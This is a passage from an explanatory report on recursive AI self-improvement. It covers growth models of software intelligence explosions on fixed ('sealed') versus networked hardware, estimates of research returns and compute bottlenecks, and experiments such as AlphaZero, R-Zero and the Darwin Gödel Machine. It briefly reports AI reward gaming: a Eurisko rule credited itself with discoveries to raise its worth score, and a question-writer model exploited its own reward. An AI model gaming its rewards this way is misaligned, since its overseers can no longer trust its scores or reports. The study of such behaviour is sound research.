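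Yampolskiy accepts that designs may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several programs tie for smallest, or if systems specialise in different environments. It is also doubtful that the smallest program would be fast, since a short program that tries every possibility is usually far slower than a long one full of special methods and stored results. No general procedure can confirm that a program is the shortest one for its job, so a system might never know that it had found the shortest program. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, so AIXI is not a single target.

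The differences between the two settings are another reason for doubt. A sealed machine with little memory needs compact code and has to ration its experiments, while a networked system with thousands of rented computers has to divide its work among distant machines. The best design for one would probably be poor for the other, even if both began with the same seed AI.

| Claim | What it assumes | Where it binds |
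|---|---|---|
| Some environments permit no self-improvement | No writable memory, no time, or nothing left to improve | Any machine in that condition, boxed or networked |
| No successor is better on average over all tasks | Every possible task has equal weight, and only tries count | No realistic setting |
| No agent can be sure of learning to do well everywhere | Some mistakes are permanent and give no warning | All four settings, though backups help with changes to software |
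| Self-revision cannot make uncomputable questions computable | Every resource the system uses is computable | All four settings, without limiting speed or skill |
| Superhuman AI must exceed Turing's limits | Human ability is at or beyond the top of the computable range | No setting, on present evidence |
| 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ, so software gains soon stall | ETH, which is false | None |
| Some problems stay slow for every program | P does not equal NP, which is open, and only exact answers to the worst cases count | All four settings, if true, for those problems only |
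| Efficiency cannot rise forever | Computers erase bits and have limited energy | All four settings, but fixed chips stop a sealed machine much earlier |
| All self-improving systems reach one design | Intelligence has a maximum, and one smallest program attains it | No setting that anyone has identified |

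## Growth models: when improvement on fixed hardware speeds up or stalls

A sealed machine cannot get faster chips, but it may be able to improve its software repeatedly. Whether those improvements speed up or slow down depends on how much each one adds to the machine's research ability and how much harder the next one is to find. Economists have studied these two effects in ordinary technology for decades, and AI researchers have adapted their equations.

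### The software-only model

The model starts with an AI that can do AI research as well as people can. Let A be the quality of its software, measured by how much useful work a given computer can do with it. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed amount of compute, C, the supply of research labour is

L = C × A

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the rest of the model to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In each unit of time, software improves by

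dA/dt = δ Lᵖ A¹⁻ᵇ

Here δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent p is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Putting the first equation into the second shows that the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to Aᵖ⁻ᵇ. Growth therefore accelerates if p is greater than b, and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express the comparison as one number, the returns to software research:

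r = p / b

In the simplest case p is 1, so research output is proportional to effort. Then r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 1.78 (2 to the power 1/1.2) times as much effort as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort and 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

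| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 35% more | 53 years | About 1,100 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, and 20 make it about a million times as efficient. When r is 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it, because something outside the model would intervene first.

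When r is 0.7, software still improves without limit, but this is not sustained compounding, because each gain adds too little to offset the growing difficulty. If p is less than 1, the threshold is still r = 1, but the doubling time changes less from one doubling to the next. With p at 0.5 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 6% less time than the last.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced methods for doing this and reported mixed estimates that left an accelerating feedback loop possible. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off such a loop. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, took r to lie between 0.4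 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI later made new estimates in two ways. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. The uncertainty was large enough that values above and below 1 were both plausible.

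Their other method used the inputs of one company, OpenAI, from late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. Ho and Whitfill gave compute about two-thirds of the weight in research and staff one-third, which puts r at about 0.96. The result is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth, and a rate of 3.7-fold a year would raise r to 1.13.

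Both methods miss research that spills over from elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind these models. OpenAI also benefits from academic research that it doesn't fund. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise the estimate of r. The measure of output is also flawed, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

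These estimates therefore do not settle whether the true value is above or below 1. They also all assume that more AI researchers are useful even without more computers for experiments, and this assumption matters a great deal for a sealed machine.

### When research also needs compute

A million AI researchers with one computer between them would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Economists describe such bottlenecks with a production function, which gives research output F from research compute K and labour L:

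Fˢ = wKˢ + (1 − w)Lˢ, where s = 1 − 1/σ

The weight w sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.8, and no amount of labour raises it above 2. The next table gives research output for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

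| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | About 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | No limit | No limit |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling can be very high. If σ is 0.9, an AGI could still do research up to 512 times as fast as before. A σ below 1 therefore means that acceleration must eventually end, but sceptics would need further evidence to show that it must end soon.

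Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software growth would be explosive on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight, 1 − w, must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

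Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, so even the middle case would require r to be above 3. All their estimates of r are below 3. Their guesses for compute's share range from 0.59 to 0.75, which would put the required r between 2.4 and 4. They also assume competitive markets, in which an input's share of spending reflects its importance.

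### Two estimates that disagree

In the model, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee that follows when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can easily replace labour.

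When research compute was measured as raw computing power, the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes, so a compute bottleneck would not stop software growth from accelerating.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so much that each experiment became more expensive even though the price of computing fell. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

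The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a method that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, raw compute is the better measure, and clever researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing their tests well. If many methods work only at one scale, researchers have to test them on large models, and progress is limited by how many large tests they can run. Whitfill and Wu allow for experiments at, say, a thousandth of full size, but they assume that this fraction stays constant. Their estimate therefore leaves out the possibility that an AGI could learn to predict large training runs from ever smaller ones, which would ease the bottleneck.

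Neither figure deserves much confidence, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially problematic for the measure based on large experiments, because it means the number of such experiments never changed. The assumption also makes the data fit the equation more closely than they otherwise would, since training compute appears on both sides.

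The higher estimate is also unstable. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but this change moves the estimate from substitutes (above 1) to complements (below 1). The uncertainty range around 0.89 also includes values slightly above 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap research output at roughly 300 times its starting level, so even this less favourable figure would allow a great deal of acceleration.

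### Diminishing returns

Many sceptics argue that self-improvement will stall because researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. This pattern is well supported in other fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

But the model already includes diminishing returns of this kind. When r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes 78% more effort than the last, and growth still accelerates because the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Chip density, for example, doubled about 21 times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, while yearly research effort doubled only about four times. If we credit all the progress to research effort, r was about 5. Human researchers could not use this high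 r to accelerate progress, because denser chips did not automatically produce more engineers.

Research effort does not deserve all the credit for progress in chips, because chip makers also spent far more on factories and equipment. Similarly, AI companies increased their compute and staff together, so it is hard to tell how much software progress extra staff would have produced alone. Ho and Whitfill add that a software-only explosion is less likely if most progress has come from better data. This concern applies especially to a sealed machine, because it lacks new data about the outside world.

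Sceptics can also argue that r will fall. A constant r means that the same proportional increase in effort always brings the same proportional gain, but software for a given task presumably has a maximum possible efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assumed that between 6 and 16 factors of ten remain before software reaches its limits. That is 20 to 53 doublings, so even a falling r could allow enormous gains. If r started at 1.2 and fell by 0.02 with each doubling, acceleration would end after ten doublings, when software was about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

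Some research also has to happen in sequence. The standard model has no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies an infinite number of them would produce infinite progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill reject this, since even the best researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next. This wait limits how fast an explosion could go, whatever the value of r.

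### Conditions for a runaway

The software-only equation is one member of a larger family. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, looked for conditions that cover many models at once. They write I for capability and show that it reaches infinity in finite time if its growth always satisfies

dI/dt ≥ aIᵐ

for some positive a and some m above 1. The runaway comes no later than

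I₀¹⁻ᵐ / (a(m − 1))

where I₀ is the starting level. If I₀ is 1, a is 0.1 per year and m is 1.5, this upper bound is 20 years. If m is 1.1, it is 100 years, so a system can be above the threshold and still have a long wait. If growth never exceeds aIᵐ with m at 1 or below, no runaway occurs.

For frozen resources, which is the case of a sealed machine, Jafari and colleagues derive the condition

q + γξ > 1

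Here q measures how strongly greater capability raises the gain from a given amount of effort. The other term is the product of γ and ξ, where ξ is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises with capability and γ is the importance of that efficiency. The condition is similar to requiring r to be above 1, in that feedback has to be strong enough to beat the rising difficulty without new hardware. Nobody has measured q, γ or ξ well enough to say whether a real system meets this condition.

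Jafari and colleagues also claim that limits on power and bandwidth can rule out a runaway. A power limit does restrict how many operations a machine performs each second, but their proof works only if, at a given processing rate, the gain in capability grows no faster than roughly in proportion to capability. If the gain grows faster, for example with the square of capability, capped power does not exclude a runaway in their equations. An operator therefore cannot conclude from power use alone that a sealed system will not accelerate.

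### Delays in the loop

Jafari and colleagues leave delays to future work, but delays change the result considerably. A new model has to finish training before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the gains add up to infinity while the generation times add up to a finite total.

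An example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. If computers that do the research take two years to double in speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If generation times instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total has no limit, and no singularity occurs however large the gains become.

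If each generation takes some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Growth can still be faster than exponential as long as the gains from each generation keep increasing. Ord thinks an explosive process is more likely to take this form.

A minimum generation time can also turn acceleration into steady exponential growth. Suppose that r is 1.2, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, and no successor is more than twice as efficient as its predecessor. The doubling time then halves every six doublings. If training and testing a successor always takes at least three months, acceleration ends after 12 doublings, when the software is about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency could then keep doubling every three months until r falls or the software nears its limits.

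*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes the delay from the start. Its test for whether small gains grow from one cycle to the next is a reproduction number similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. If we write h for the rate at which research gets harder, it is

R = χa / h

The feedback strength a is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of capability could bring, and χ is the share of this rise that remains after testing, training and deployment. Suppose a small capability gain could make research 6% more productive, half of this rise remains, and the same gain makes further progress 2% harder. Then R is 3% / 2% = 1.5, and the effects of the gain grow. If only a quarter of the rise remains, R is 1.5% / 2% = 0.75, and the effects fade.

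The delay does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast an extra gain can grow, because the gain can multiply by at most R in each cycle. With R at 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most double every six months. Adding researchers or compute brings the system closer to this maximum, but only a higher R or a shorter cycle raises it.

The same work models four levels of feedback, with a fixed upper limit of 1 on capability. It sets AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the delay at six months. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI in 24 years.

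| Feedback strength, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or h. They show that the effect of feedback doesn't jump when R reaches 1. Even with R far below 1, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In every case R falls below 1 as capability approaches the fixed limit, so amplification is temporary. A new kind of AI system could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

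R can also be above 1 for a group when it is below 1 for every member. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements passing from one to the other add 0.4. The combined R is 1.1. An isolated laboratory would lose the contribution from others, so its gains could start to shrink instead of grow even if its hardware stayed the same.

### Efficiency and intelligence

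The software-only model describes how many AI researchers a computer can run. Ord points out that this makes it a model of a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. The difference matters because more copies of an AI cannot always replace a more intelligent one. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. But a small rise in intelligence might be worth far more than doubling the number of researchers, in which case the model understates the feedback.

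Even a single ability is difficult to put into such equations, because it has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether returns appear to be increasing or diminishing can therefore depend on the unit. Ord shows that the test for a singularity depends less on the unit, because a quantity goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does.

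Measurements over a short period also cannot show whether growth will lead to a singularity, because that depends on how growth behaves at every later level of capability. Strong returns now could weaken later, or weak returns could strengthen. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never produce a singularity. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that improvement over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration.

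Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments that would provide better evidence. The first would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, which would test the compute bottleneck directly. The second would check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This bears on the point that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but it needs enough compute for a leading company's largest training run.

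### Fixed and growing hardware

Steadily growing hardware can keep software improving at a steady rate even when r is low, because new computers can run more AI researchers, whose extra effort makes up for the rising difficulty. In the simplest model with r at 0.7, software improves ever more slowly on fixed hardware, but if hardware keeps doubling at a steady rate, software eventually doubles about 2.3 times for every doubling of hardware.

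The bottleneck matters in both cases. The following results are for r = 1.2, with research output proportional to effort and no delays or upper limits.

| How compute and labour combine | Each software doubling on fixed hardware | Long-run result if hardware keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Labour can replace compute (σ above 1) | Takes 11% less time than the last | Software accelerates even faster |
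| Intermediate case (σ = 1, compute has two-thirds of the weight) | Takes 41% more time | Software doubles twice per hardware doubling |
| Compute limits research (σ below 1) | Takes 78% more time once the limit binds | Software doubles 1.2 times per hardware doubling |

A sealed machine with fixed hardware could therefore keep compounding its gains only if r is high enough and labour can largely replace compute. Otherwise, it can still make its software many times better, but more and more slowly. It can delay the slowdown a little by moving chips from running researchers to running experiments as its software improves. But if half its chips ran researchers at the start, this could at most double the compute for experiments.

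Fixed hardware might also be too small to run the successors that the research makes possible. In one example, *Recursive Criticality* supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, after allowing for better software. A machine with eight times the compute that AGI needs could then run an AGI with plenty to spare, but it could not run a superintelligence without more hardware.

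New chips do not remove every bottleneck. If the number of large experiments limits research, and the system uses all its new hardware to train larger models, each experiment takes more compute and the number it can run stays the same. It would have to keep its models smaller than its hardware allows to run more experiments.

In these models, a supplied data centre is more like a networked system than a sealed machine, as long as its operators can add computers as quickly as the networked system can rent them.

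## Experiments with self-improving systems in closed settings

The growth models depend on how much one improvement helps with the next, and small experiments offer some direct evidence on this. Researchers have built systems that change their own rules, weights or scaffolds with little or no new information from outside, and have recorded how much each one improved.

### Eurisko and AlphaZero

Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, was the first well-known program of this kind. His earlier program AM explored mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb, and Lenat thought it eventually stopped making new discoveries because those rules never changed. Eurisko could study and change its rules, including the rules for changing rules. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule led to something valuable.

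In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. It won again the next year under changed rules. The evaluator was partly a simulation of the game's battles and partly Lenat, who regularly went through the results and threw out bad ideas. He credited about 60% of the first win to himself and 40% to the program. One of Eurisko's new rules quickly reached almost the highest possible worth rating, but Lenat found that it only looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to their list of creators. He eventually decided that programs like Eurisko needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

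AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needed no human to judge its play, because the rules of chess, shogi and Go determine who wins. Training changed only the weights of a neural network, which started at random values. At each move, the program used the network to search ahead, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. The network was then trained to imitate the search, which improved later searches. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, and improved little over the next five hours.

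AlphaZero's gains compounded because a stronger network produced better games to learn from. But its designers had set the search procedure and the training algorithm in advance, and skill at chess could not improve either.

### Language models that set their own exercises

Computer code gives a language model something like the rules of chess, because running a program shows what it does. In 2025, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to train a model on exercises that it invented itself:

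1. The model writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice, and the exercise counts only if the program finishes without an error and gives the same output both times.
2. The model then solves exercises of three kinds. It predicts a program's output, finds an input that would give a stated output, or writes a program that fits some examples.
3. Python checks the answers, and correct ones earn a reward.
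4. The model also earns a reward for setting the exercise, equal to 1 minus its success rate in solving it. An exercise that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. One that it always or never solves earns nothing.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights for both roles. The Python interpreter, the kinds of exercise, the reward rules and the training algorithm stay the same throughout.

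A coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all its exercises were about code. Similar models with 3 billion and 14 billion weights gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. On tests resembling the exercises, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving. This counts as improvement on an equipped sealed machine, since neither Python nor the model needs a network.

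### Voting instead of checking

An interpreter can't check the answers to many questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to train a model without one by making two copies of it, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the most reward when about half of the answers match the most common one, and loses reward for repeating itself. In each round it writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers matched.

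The model can still learn from a majority vote over its own answers, even though the loop is closed. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the Solver picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 11 independent attempts is then right about 75% of the time, so training on the majority answer helps on average. If the Solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and training usually reinforces the mistake. Once the Solver always gives the same answer, voting can't improve on a single attempt, and the Challenger has to find new questions.

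*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to open-ended requests, such as giving advice or writing a story, where answers rarely match exactly. One model writes a request and a hint. A second model answers with and without the hint, then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The first model receives a higher reward when the hint lowers the probability that the second model assigns to its original answer. No judge checks whether the hinted answer is better, but the method's theoretical guarantee assumes that it usually is.

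The next table gives the scores that *R-Zero*'s project page and the *G-Zero* paper report for each round.

| System and model | Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 8B | Mathematics | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| G-Zero, Qwen3 8B | Seven mixed scores | 34.0 | 35.0 | 35.4 | Not run |
| G-Zero, Llama 3.1 8B | Seven mixed scores | 42.8 | 43.1 | 43.9 | Not run |

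In R-Zero, the first round produced about 84% of the smaller model's total gain and 76% of the larger model's. Training the Challenger also mattered less than the idea of co-evolution might suggest, since the 8B model made about half of its eventual gain, reaching 51.9, with questions from an untrained Challenger.

With continued training, R-Zero models of every size eventually got worse, and smaller ones did so sooner. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked in the first round, while one with 4 billion kept improving for three. One cause was that harder questions made the vote less reliable. The technology site VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of the self-made answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

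*G-Zero* describes its gains as compounding because Llama improved more in the second round than in the first. Two rounds are too few to establish this, and Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with mathematics scores that rose by about 3 points in the first round and not at all in the second. Four of the seven scores in the overall average are versions of the same instruction-following test. G-Zero did avoid some of R-Zero's side effects. In the same comparison, R-Zero improved Qwen3's mathematics more than G-Zero did but lowered the overall average of both models, to 32.6 and 40.9.

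### Attempts to keep self-play going

A later paper, *R-Diverse*, traces the decline to questions that look varied but repeat the same underlying patterns. R-Zero penalises repetition only within a batch, so a Challenger can reuse old ideas in later rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the decline to the question-writer learning to exploit its reward.

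One remedy is to add human data from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the Solver's training. Another remedy is to improve the evaluator along with the rest of the system. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to do this by training a judge during self-play. This leaves one fewer fixed part in the loop, but the judge can drift together with the model it grades.

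*Dr. Zero* (2026) trained agents that write their own questions and answer them with a search engine. In the second round, the 3B agent improved by 2.2% while the 7B agent's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360, and further rounds added little or nothing. Access to documents therefore does not guarantee continued improvement.

*RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to find places in satellite images without human labels. The model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and then nearly levelled off. Accuracy kept rising when the experimenters repeatedly doubled the pool of data. A sealed machine could produce more exercises but could not obtain more satellite images.

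### What the models had already learned

"Zero data" in the names of these systems means that nobody supplied exercises or answers for the self-play stage. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Qwen2.5, the main family in *Absolute Zero*, trained on about 18 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. Both collections included a lot of code and mathematics. The Llama model in *G-Zero* had also been trained further to follow instructions.

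Self-play may therefore partly bring out abilities that a model already has. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with random rewards, assigned regardless of whether an answer was right. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Self-play gains on Qwen models alone are therefore weak evidence of new ability. In *Absolute Zero*, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2.

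A more recent experiment, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), uses no human text. It starts with two models, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes programs, a computer runs them to produce strings of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each next byte. The generator earns a reward when a string pushes the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving, which suggests that the string is neither too easy nor too hard. The learner gets steadily better at predicting real data it has never trained on, and the improvement follows a predictable curve as compute increases. It also becomes able to learn new tasks from a few examples without any change to its weights.

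This is consistent with the limits on information in a sealed machine. Text and other natural data contain repetition, nesting and similar regularities that many programs also produce, so a learner can prepare for them without seeing the data. It cannot learn facts such as a country's capital this way. The work is a proof of concept, but it weakens the objection that self-play can only bring out what people have already written.

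### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Other systems rewrite their scaffold without changing the model's weights. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues took a short program that used a language model to improve other programs and had it improve its own code too. Over successive rounds, the program got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the best-known system of this type. It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests, and keeps an archive of earlier versions, much as evolution keeps many lineages alive. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each cycle then went as follows:

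1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the suggestion by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt 200 in all.
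5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. A new agent that scores 20% gets about 0.05, so the system still tries weak agents occasionally. Trying weak agents mattered because the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

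After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text. It also made several attempts at each task, retried when it had changed only test files, and used a model to choose the best attempt. A leading human-designed scaffold solved 51% of the same tasks.

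A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the small set of tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents on a few tasks favours agents that scored well by chance, so the full benchmark gives the better estimate of the improvement.

### Did self-improvement help?

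The experiment's controls separate the benefit of self-improvement from the benefit of simply trying many changes. The Polyglot scores here are for the small set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

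When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so most of the gain came from an unchanging improver trying many edits. Letting the modified agents make further changes added another 11 points. The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better at changing themselves. It was about 51% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change.

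These experiments provide some of the clearest evidence for recursive self-improvement, but the evidence is limited. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the two controls with cost estimates cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison does not show which method gains more for the same money. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so evaluation probably accounted for much of the total. Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot experiment three times and got similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They did not establish whether more cycles would bring further gains.

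The improvements carried over to some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. But the agent from the Polyglot run added only about one point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, so some of its changes may have mainly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

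The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model stayed frozen throughout, as did its rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. Jenny Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its training code and produce a new model, but they did not attempt this because of the compute it would need. The frozen model limited what a better scaffold could achieve. By late 2025, newer models were scoring about 70% on SWE-bench with scaffolds as simple as the Darwin Gödel Machine's initial one.

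The agents worked in isolated environments, but the models behind them ran on their developers' servers. Repeating the experiment on a sealed machine would require running a model of similar quality on that machine's own hardware.

### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. In 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that this is often untrue, because a high-scoring agent can have poor descendants. In their Huxley-Gödel Machine, they therefore score an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. Wang's team reports that this produced better agents in less computing time. However, the measure is informative only once an agent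 has descendants, so agents still have to be tested.

Live-SWE-agent, also from 2025, adds to its own tools while working on a software problem, so it can improve within a single task without a long search.

Other systems can modify more of their own improvement process. Gödel Agent (2024) rewrites its own code while it runs, including the code that makes the changes. Hyperagents (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also makes its procedure for modifying agents editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that both systems made gains in more than one field. They come closer to recursion in the strict sense, but they still use a language model that the process does not retrain.

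### When generated data replace real data

Other experiments produced model collapse instead of improvement. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, a later model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

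Even in the original experiment, keeping 10% of the real data in every round left only a minor loss, though news reports often presented model collapse as the inevitable result of training AI on AI-generated text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on children's stories for several generations. The error on real stories kept rising when each generation's text replaced the last, but not when the researchers kept all the earlier text, including the original stories.

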